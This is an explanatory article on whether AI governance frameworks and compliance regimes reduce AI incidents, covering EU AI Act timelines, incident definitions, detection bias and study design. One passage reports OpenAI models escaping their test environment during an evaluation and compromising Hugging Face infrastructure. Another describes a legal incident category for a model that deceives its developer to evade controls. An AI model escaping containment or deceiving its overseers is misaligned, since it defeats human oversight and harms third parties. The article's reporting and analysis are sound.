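# Do AI governance checklists and compliance frameworks reduce incidents? The evidence so far

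## What the frameworks require and how they are supposed to prevent failures

AI governance frameworks are sets of requirements for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. They range from one-page checklists to certified management standards and binding law, and their sponsors defend them mainly as a way to prevent harm. There is little direct evidence on whether organisations that adopt them go on to have fewer or milder AI failures. Most existing research measures whether an organisation adopted a framework or produced the paperwork, and very little of it tracks the AI systems afterwards to count failures.

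A company can adopt a framework without changing how its engineers work, and changes in their work may not reduce product failures. It therefore helps to separate three levels of evidence: adoption (whether the framework is in place), practice (whether daily work changed) and outcome (whether failures changed). Suppose a mid-sized European bank builds a model to score applicants for personal loans.

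### What the bank would have to do

The lightest instrument is a checklist, a fixed list of questions or steps to complete before or during a task. Before the bank releases its model, the project lead might work through perhaps twenty questions, such as which applicants are missing from the training data, whether anyone compared error rates for young and old applicants, and who can switch the model off and whether that person has ever tried. Somebody signs the list, and the release goes ahead. A checklist helps catch steps that a competent team knows about but forgets under deadline. It is much less useful to a team that doesn't know how to compare error rates.

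The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and covers far more ground. It has four functions. Under "govern", the bank decides who is responsible for AI risk and how much of it to tolerate. Under "map", it writes down what the model is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. Under "measure", it tests for those problems and tracks them. Under "manage", it ranks them, fixes some, accepts others and plans how to respond if one gets through. NIST does not inspect the result. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue that neither this framework nor the EU's AI law gives enough procedural detail for organisations to apply it consistently. For example, the bank could use any of several incompatible measures of fairness for its loan model and truthfully report that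 it had measured fairness.

ISO/IEC 42001, published by two international standards bodies in December 2023, is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes. Certification requires an audit, meaning an examination against stated criteria by insiders or outsiders. Sigman (2025), a manager at Schellman, a firm that sells these audits, describes the procedure in *ISO 42001*. In stage 1, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reads the organisation's policies and documents to judge the design of its management system and its readiness for the full audit. In stage 2, which takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches processes run and collects evidence on the standard's 38 controls, which cover areas such as impact assessments, data management and the life cycle of AI systems. After correcting any shortcomings, the organisation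 receives a certificate valid for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in years two and three.

Certification is thus an outside body's formal statement that the bank's management system, not its model, meets the standard. In principle the bank could hold a valid certificate while its model treated older applicants unfairly, as long as the bank had a working process for assessing such risks and could show the evidence. New York City's law on hiring software, by contrast, calls for an audit of the system itself. The value of a certificate also depends on who issues it. An accreditation body watches an accredited auditor at work and repeats its review every year, but unaccredited auditors issue certificates too. Sigman recalls one organisation that claimed to be the first with a certificate before the final draft of the standard was out.

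The EU's AI Act of 2024 is law, so the bank cannot opt out. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people loans among the high-risk uses, and three of the duties for high-risk systems bear directly on failures. Article 9 requires a process for identifying and evaluating the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life (text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 9 Risk management system*). The provider, meaning the company that builds the system or puts it on the market, must also monitor how it performs after release and report any "serious incident" to the authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

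### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

Almost none of this binds the bank yet. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the core high-risk duties until December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Other parts of the Act kept to their schedule, according to the law firm Cooley.

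| EU duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | In force since February 2025. A ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
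| High-risk duties, stand-alone uses (credit, hiring, education) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products (such as medical devices) | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Lawmakers did not postpone the part of the Act that covers monitoring and incident reporting, so both duties have formally applied since August 2026. But Article 111(2), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives in its amended form, exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk chapter takes effect, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers every high-risk system in use today. On a plain reading, then, nobody has to file a serious-incident report for a high-risk system this winter, and a loan model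 that the bank launches next month could stay exempt for years.

In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still listed the final guidance on incident reports as unpublished, and several countries had yet to appoint supervisors. No provider has yet had to follow the EU's high-risk rules, so evidence on whether they reduce failures will not be available until 2028 at the earliest.

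Frameworks are more developed for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies write their own safety frameworks, which typically name the capabilities the company would regard as dangerous, the tests for them and the safeguards it promises to have ready. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for such models adds requirements about responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer's framework must describe who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The developer must also give those people staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy "risk culture". The Commission's report supplies a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities.

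In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. By late November, the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

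### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Databases and laws define the term differently, and Sidhu and colleagues compare their definitions. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that relies mostly on media reports, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events that actually caused injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or damaged property, communities or the environment. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower still on most of these points, because harm to health or property must be serious and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible.

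California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, has a short list of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that materialised. One item requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has since adopted California's definition.

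Suppose the bank's testers notice, a week before launch, that the model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. The AIID could record this as a near harm, but only if someone outside the bank heard about it. It would not be an incident under the OECD's or the EU's definitions. If the bank launches anyway and refuses two thousand people, that is an OECD incident, and probably a serious one in the EU's sense once the rules apply. The law firm A&O Shearman, in its account of the draft EU guidance, gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what a financial firm would have to report. California's law doesn't apply because the bank doesn't develop frontier models. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether the two thousand refusals count as one incident or two thousand, which is one of several reasons why raw incident counts mislead.

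### From adoption to fewer failures

All these instruments are supposed to prevent failures in roughly the same way. An organisation adopts a framework, which changes how its staff work. They find faults they would otherwise have missed, the organisation fixes those faults, and its systems then fail less often or less badly. Incident reporting adds feedback after a failure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) presents it as an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, and as a way of holding providers accountable. If that works, reporting a failure at one bank could prevent a failure at another, even if the first bank's own record never improves.

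At the bank, the checklist could prompt a tester to compare refusal rates by age. If the tester found a gap, an engineer could trace it to a variable that stands in for retirement. The bank would then drop the variable, and several hundred creditworthy pensioners would get their loans.

The process can stop at any point. A bank's compliance department may fill in the checklist without consulting the data team, so nothing changes in practice. Or the data team may run the wrong fairness test. Comparing men with women, for example, will not reveal a problem with pensioners. Agarwal and Nene observe that a law can require a fairness assessment without specifying the method, benchmark or tool.

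Monitoring after launch may also miss the fault. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Faults in a loan model are probably harder to catch than faults in a cloud service, because refused applicants seldom learn that the model made an error and can't compare their files with other applicants' files.

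Finding a fault in a model does not ensure that it gets fixed. A bank's risk committee can decide that retraining would cost too much and record the risk as accepted, and its documents will still be in order. Even fixing the fault may not reduce harm. Retraining can shift the errors onto another group of applicants, or the bank, reassured by its certificate, may extend the model to mortgages, where a wrong refusal does more harm.

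Losses along such a chain multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after adoption succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. Then only about 24% of adoptions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would lead to fewer or milder failures. Real steps are surely not independent. A bank that tests seriously will probably also fix the problems it finds, so the figure could be much higher for conscientious firms and close to zero for the rest. Either way, a high adoption rate is weak evidence about outcomes. A study of what firms do in practice is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the last steps succeed.

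### How much companies disclose

The broadest current figures on real companies cover only what they disclose about the start of this chain. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 mostly large companies in 11 sectors. Of these, 43.7% publicly communicate that they have an AI strategy and 40% report oversight of AI by the board or a committee. Only 13% say they align their strategy with a formal governance framework, and just over half of that group name the EU AI Act. Of all the companies, 12.4% disclose a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 72% report no AI impact assessment of any kind.

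That last number comes from data collected by a language model, which went through each company's public documents and filled in an answer only where the text gave explicit evidence for it. Vague passages were recorded as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct and add to their entries. Requiring explicit evidence guards against guesses in a company's favour, but it means that a company that runs thorough impact assessments and never mentions them looks the same as one that runs none. Thomson Reuters, summarising the findings on its own site, wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the data show only that 72% did not report any.

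An earlier sample of 1,000 companies from the same project gives slightly more direct evidence of practice. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) found that, among companies with an AI strategy, 76% reported management-level oversight, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required employees to acknowledge them. Some of that gap may again exist because companies did not report what they do. Even so, 41% is a generous estimate of how many companies changed the way their employees work, since an employee can acknowledge a policy without reading it.

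## Why the effect is hard to measure

Failures might seem easier to study than company policies, because public databases now hold thousands of AI incidents. A researcher could count a company's incidents before and after it adopts a framework, or compare adopters with other companies. Both comparisons can mislead, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × chance that someone notices and reports a failure

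The number of recorded incidents depends on exposure, the failure rate and the share of failures that end up in a database. Exposure is how much people use a system, counted in miles, loan decisions or conversations. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, which a framework should reduce. Suppose a bank's model decides 100,000 loan applications a year and gets one in 1,000 badly wrong. It makes 100 serious errors, and if one in ten is recorded, the database will show 10. If the bank then doubles its lending, the database will show 20, even though the model's failure rate hasn't changed.

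*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to appear in an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it has to survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, a database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. An incident in which a chatbot shocks an American user passes easily, but harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably doesn't. In the paper's example, no claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

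They also worked through an example, estimating how often US users who raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot got replies that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They used figures OpenAI had published about its users and its models' replies, and assumed that other chatbots resembled ChatGPT.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
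| Estimated conversations about self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful replies per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | Down 45% |

The number of incidents recorded in the AIID rose sixfold, while the estimated share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half. That estimate is rough and relies on OpenAI's own assessment of its models. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for error in every input, their simulation gave a 59% chance that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, a 10% chance that the rate had risen, and a 32% chance of no clear trend. The incident counts are no more reliable. Only six of the twelve AIID entries for 2025 are individual cases, and the rest are reports of safety tests and general accounts of the problem. The OECD's incident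 monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

### The detection effect

Suppose firm A, a bank, has 100 failures and notices 10% of them, so it records 10. Firm B has only 50 failures but looks harder and notices 60%, so it records 30. Firm B is safer, but its incident count makes it look three times worse.

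A company's recorded incidents can rise even as its failures fall. If a company that had been noticing 10% of its failures halved them under a new framework and began noticing 60% of the rest, its recorded incidents would triple. Many frameworks call for monitoring after launch, so a rise in recorded incidents is a natural result of a framework that works. Recorded incidents could also fall because the company has stopped looking for failures.

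Carmakers differ widely in how much they learn about their cars' crashes. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires them to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, cautions that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a rival because it learns of more. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) gives two examples from a federal investigation of Ford's driver-assistance system, BlueCruise. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators contacted Ford. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but that system wasn't designed to transmit crash data.

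Researchers faced this problem early when they compared driverless cars with human drivers. California required companies to report every collision, however minor, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, a study that Google commissioned from Virginia Tech, gives estimates of the unreported share that range from 15.4% to 59.7%. After adjusting for unreported crashes and for severity, the study put self-driving cars at 3.2 crashes per million miles and conventional cars at 4.2 (Carrier Management, 2016). But using the highest estimate instead of the lowest roughly doubles the human crash rate, a larger change than the gap between the two kinds of car, so which kind had the lower rate depended on the correction for unreported crashes.

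A decade later, the correction is still large. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, examined 736 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA, all on public roads with the automation engaged. It estimates that human drivers would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. The rules at the time counted even minor scrapes as crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park.

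### Media reports against mandatory reports

California also offers a rare test of a media-based database. Companies that test autonomous vehicles there must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, set the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID beside those reports over what they give as 85 months, ending in February 2025. (The start date they print, January 2019, would make it 74.)

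The AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, so variation in one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because press coverage takes time, the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199 and not statistically significant.

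They then sorted every month in each series into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion", based on how many incidents it had and whether the number was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.062. The phases could not match in 46 of the months, because the AIID had no incidents in those months and California had at least one collision in every month. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

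Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the same six months, autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose because the press was covering the story. The rise was too small to be statistically significant, but a researcher who relied on the AIID would not have seen that taking the cars off the road had reduced collisions.

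Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID incidents by autonomous miles driven in California, for the four years with mileage data. The raw count was flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the whole period, against an average of 1.67. That would be a big improvement, but with a p-value of 0.274 it could easily be chance. The rate is also unreliable because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California.

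That mismatch probably also explains some of the low correlation. The AIID series includes events that no collision report would cover, such as allegations in 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The comparison shows that the monthly AIID count is almost useless for measuring how often these vehicles collide, but given this difference in coverage, it doesn't show that journalists missed most of California's serious crashes. Few AI products get as much press attention as driverless cars, so an AIID count for loan models would presumably be even less informative, and there would be no mileage figure to compare it with.

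A study built on such a database can therefore show that a kind of failure has happened at least a certain number of times, but not that failures became rarer after a company adopted a framework. Before-and-after tests of laws that use the same records have the same problem. It is also hard to show from these records that failures became milder. Abraham and colleagues tried weighting incidents by severity and found none of the 75 rated "severe", although the period included fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018. The rating they had to use seems to reflect national-security impact more than physical injury.

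### Other explanations for a difference

Even with better records, several other factors could be mistaken for the effect of a framework. The most familiar is selection, where companies that adopt a framework already differ from those that don't. A firm that pays for voluntary certification may have had careful engineers all along. Among robotaxi companies, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Waymo was safer than human drivers, but this doesn't show that publishing mileage makes cars safer, since a company with good figures has more reason to publish them.

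Companies also tend to act after something has gone wrong. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after the 2023 crash. If it had adopted a management standard in the same month, a before-and-after comparison would have made the standard look very effective, when collisions had fallen because the cars were off the road. Even when a company keeps operating, an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In the AIID series, reported incidents returned to their usual level within six to twelve months of the Tesla and Uber deaths, so almost anything a company adopted at the peak would have seemed to work. Comparisons between companies are distorted in the opposite direction, because if trouble prompts adoption, adopters will have worse histories.

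Company size also distorts comparisons. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the incidents. These companies have enormous numbers of users and can afford large compliance departments. A comparison that didn't adjust for size would probably find that companies with more governance have more incidents, but this would mostly reflect how many users they have.

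Several things can also change at once. Allmendinger and colleagues mainly studied whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk behind each incident. The share of incidents whose risk type a company disclosed neither before nor after the event fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and a US executive order on AI followed that October. The data can't separate the effects of these events, so the drop can't be credited to the AI Act. The researchers suspect a shock common to all companies, because disclosure of many different risks rose together after ChatGPT's release.

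Incident counts also depend on who reports. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. A framework could multiply that number by making companies slightly more candid, or cut it by making their lawyers more cautious, without any change in their products. Survey answers about a company's own incidents have the same weakness. Insurance claims are less affected because they don't rely on a company's own incident reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, with 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This comparison can't show whether any framework made Waymo safer, but a study of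 frameworks could also use insurance claims as its measure.

Finally, a rule can change what companies have to report. An amendment to NHTSA's reporting order took effect in June 2025. It added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles and ended most duplicate reports of the same crash, according to a notice in the Federal Register. These changes should reduce the number of reports even if every car drives as before. A new duty to report would increase it.

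### How many companies a study would need

Serious incidents are rare at most companies, so yearly counts vary a lot by chance. In the Allmendinger data, the roughly 140 companies outside the five largest had about 456 incidents in just under eleven years, or roughly 0.3 per company per year. The rate for a typical adopter is probably lower, because the data include only companies with at least one incident.

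Suppose that a framework cuts the rate by 20%, from 0.3 to 0.24. The standard formula, which appears in McGill University's *Sample Size Rates*, gives the observation time T that each group needs:

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the incident rates without and with the framework. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With these rates:

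T = 7.84 × 0.54 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 1,180 firm-years

A study would need about 1,180 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year) with the framework and as many without it. If a researcher could split 140 companies evenly between the two groups, the study would take about 17 years.

| Fall in the incident rate | Firm-years per group at 0.3 incidents a year | Firm-years per group at 0.1 incidents a year |
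|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,970 | 14,900 |
| 20% | 1,180 | 3,530 |
| 50% | 160 | 470 |

A fairly small study could detect the effect of a framework that halved incidents, but it would probably miss a smaller effect that was still useful. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

These figures are minimums. The formula assumes that incident counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. That holds if incidents occur independently at a constant rate, but real incidents cluster. In the driverless-car series, the variance was 1.2 times the mean when Abraham and colleagues dated incidents by when they happened, and at least 12 times the mean when they used the date of report. The required sample grows by roughly the same factor, to about 1,400 firm-years in the first case and 14,000 in the second. Large differences between companies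 would increase it further.

A framework can also help people notice more failures, so recorded incidents may not fall even when actual failures do. Suppose a framework cuts failures from 100 to 80 but raises the share that people notice from 40% to 50%. The recorded count is 40 both before and after, and including more companies in the study would not correct this.

A study could use a smaller sample if it counted events more common than public incidents. At 30 events per company per year, the formula gives a requirement of only about 12 firm-years in each group. Near misses might be frequent enough, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking them, whereas mature high-risk industries record them routinely.

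### Which designs deal with which problem

Three study designs remove some of these confounds. A randomised trial assigns the framework by chance. A staggered-adoption study compares companies that have already adopted the framework with those that will adopt it later. A matched study compares each adopter with a similar company that did not adopt.

| Problem | Randomised trial | Staggered adoption | Matched comparison |
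|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Solved | Solved for differences that stay constant over time | Solved only for traits the researcher can observe |
| Adoption after an incident | Solved | Solved only if someone else sets the dates | Partly solved by matching on past incidents |
| Company size and exposure | Solved on average | Needs exposure data | Needs exposure data |
| Other changes at the same time | Solved if they affect both groups alike | Solved if they affect all companies alike | Solved if they affect both groups alike |
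| Detection, self-report and changed reporting | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |

Randomisation could be practical where a regulator has too few inspectors to audit every lender this year. The regulator could draw lots to decide who goes first, then compare those lenders with the ones still waiting. A lender's culture, size and recent history would no longer influence when it was audited.

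Matching is easier to arrange, but the IIHS study shows that a good match still takes a lot of work. The researchers discarded hundreds of redundant records, kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. A comparison that ignored location could have produced different figures for the same cars. Companies are much harder to match than miles driven, because nobody publishes a measure of how seriously managers take safety.

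The EU's staggered timetable provides only a weak test of whether its rules for high-risk AI reduce incidents. Lawmakers set the dates, so the timing doesn't depend on whether a company had a bad year, and the rules apply to stand-alone systems eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products. But credit scoring and medical devices have little in common, and eight months is short for measuring rare events. More seriously, older high-risk systems are exempt from both the safety duties and incident reporting. Official reports will therefore cover only systems that have to comply, with no earlier period or exempt group for comparison.

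None of the three designs fixes the problem in the last row of the table, which depends on how researchers measure failures. To fix it, researchers would have to measure failures themselves, in the same way for both groups. For lenders, they could send the same set of fictional applications, differing only in the applicant's age, to banks with and without the framework, and count the wrong refusals. Every bank would then face the same number of decisions, and the count would not depend on banks noticing or reporting their own failures.

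## The theory: how compliance could improve safety or take its place

Suppose researchers sent those fictional loan applications to a hundred banks and found that banks with a governance framework wrongly refused as many pensioners as banks without one. The framework may have changed nothing, or it may have made some teams more careful but taken testers away from others, so that the two effects cancelled out. A regulator who knew which had happened might enforce the rules harder in the first case and cut them back in the second. Most of the theory about which is more likely comes from research on factories, schools and employment law, and much of it is decades old.

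### How compliance could help

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort safety rules by the stage at which government steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan by looking for its own hazards, choosing ways to control them, writing procedures and checking that they work. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is largely management-based, and ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard, takes the same approach.

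They recommend management-based rules where government can't cheaply measure the harm and where firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technical fix to suit them all. US meat plants met both conditions in the 1990s. Federal inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes, and perishable meat sometimes had to ship before the laboratory results came back. So in 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each plant to map its own process, find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit at each point and monitor it. AI seems to meet both conditions too. A regulator can't easily see which loan refusals were wrong, and a loan model has little in common with a medical chatbot.

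Much of the benefit would come from requiring firms to look for hazards. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. Planning is therefore worth $100,000 on average, so if it costs $150,000, the firm won't do it, and nobody will find the hazards it would have exposed. A firm that is required to plan may find those hazards, and it will often fix the ones that are cheap to fix because doing so is in its own interest. Massachusetts relies on this by requiring heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out. About 80% of surveyed facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans.

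*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which draws on the experience of AI auditors, makes a stronger case for process. It says real AI systems fail mainly through poor governance, and that they discriminate because no process required a fairness test before launch, even though the bias could have been fixed. If that is right, fairly basic requirements would prevent a lot of harm. But finding a biased model and no fairness test doesn't show that the company would have acted on the test results.

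A framework can also give more influence to people inside a company who raise concerns. If the bank has to name one person who is accountable for the loan model, that person has a reason to ask awkward questions before launch. A tester who wants two more weeks can point to a requirement instead of relying on her manager's patience. A junior colleague who notices that the team has forgotten a step can point to a checklist. How much this helps depends on whether safety staff can reach anyone with power. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites a proposal by Schuett (2025) for frontier AI companies to have an internal audit team with direct access to the board.

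Finally, compliance creates records that people can learn from, if staff are willing to write down what went wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries. Few tried to serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer a report. US aviation authorities handed their voluntary system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. The European Commission intends the EU's serious-incident reports to serve both purposes, but this evidence suggests that will be hard.

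### When finding a fault is expensive

The incentive to look can also run the other way. Coglianese and Lazer extend their example by adding a 10% chance that planning uncovers a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator then forces the firm to make it at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of planning becomes:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm is now better off not knowing about the expensive hazard. If it has to plan anyway, its best option is a plan that omits it. The regulator's task therefore depends on what the firm stands to gain at each stage.

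| Does the firm expect to gain from planning? | Does it gain from carrying out the plan? | What the regulator has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness that the firm can't hide costly findings |
| No | No | Both planning and carrying out the plan |

Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most often gain from neither, which is also the hardest case to police. At the meat plants, the Department of Agriculture carried out 47 in-depth reviews in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Even so, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The department had also introduced direct limits on Salmonella, backed by laboratory tests, and these may account for much of the drop. Because the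 figures only compare before with after and have no control group, they can't show whether sloppy planning helped.

### Compliance on paper

Sociologists had explained such incomplete plans much earlier. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, which brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. These structures often don't fit the work, since general rules have to meet particular cases, so organisations loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely, goals become vague, and data on results disappear. In their examples, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", and schools produce students rather than learning. Inspections become ceremonial,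 because a real inspection could expose the gap between the formal structure and the work.

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Carmakers have less room for it than schools, because a customer can inspect a car. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where results are hard to measure, which is also where Meyer and Rowan predict paper compliance. Both can be right about the same industry. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that rule out other kinds of regulation may also make it hard for government to tell what good management is.

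The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do, and employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews research which found that these measures were often ineffective. Some employers, for example, set up compliance offices without real authority to change how managers hired or promoted people.

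AI researchers have borrowed the argument under several names. "Ethics washing" usually means adopting voluntary principles that improve a company's reputation but don't constrain what it does. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* formally models "proxy compliance", which arises when visible signals cost less than real fixes and enforcement depends on evidence that outsiders can verify. If the bank can write a fairness report for €50,000 or rebuild its model for €500,000, and the regulator sees only the report, the bank will write the report, even if nobody there is cynical.

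Meyer and Rowan themselves argue that the confidence surrounding such structures is "in no way fraudulent", because staff who publicly commit to a policy also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. In the employment research, Krieger and colleagues report that agreements holding employers accountable for goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and diversity evaluations did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book, leaves open the general question of when symbolic structures work.

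Governance checklists and compliance frameworks plausibly work when outsiders can check a concrete result. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns that voluntary promises to mark AI-generated content invite symbolic compliance, but adds that watermarking makes the problem testable, since anyone with the right tool can look for the mark.

### Audits that check other checks

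An audit should make sure that an organisation's practice matches its documents, but auditors can end up examining only the documents. Power's *The Audit Society*, subtitled "rituals of verification", describes how auditing spread from financial accounts to medicine, technology, the environment and teaching, beginning in the early 1980s. Auditors who can't judge the work directly may judge the organisation's system for controlling it instead, and staff may then arrange their work to leave a good audit trail. Power's later reply to critics, *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), points to a model of the audit trail as a "formative process", meaning one that shapes the organisation being audited.

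Seafood inspection shows how little an inspector may see. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the US Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year and examined a single product line on each visit. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork instead. Private auditors could visit more often, but their clients pay them, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Researchers have since tested this incentive in a field experiment.

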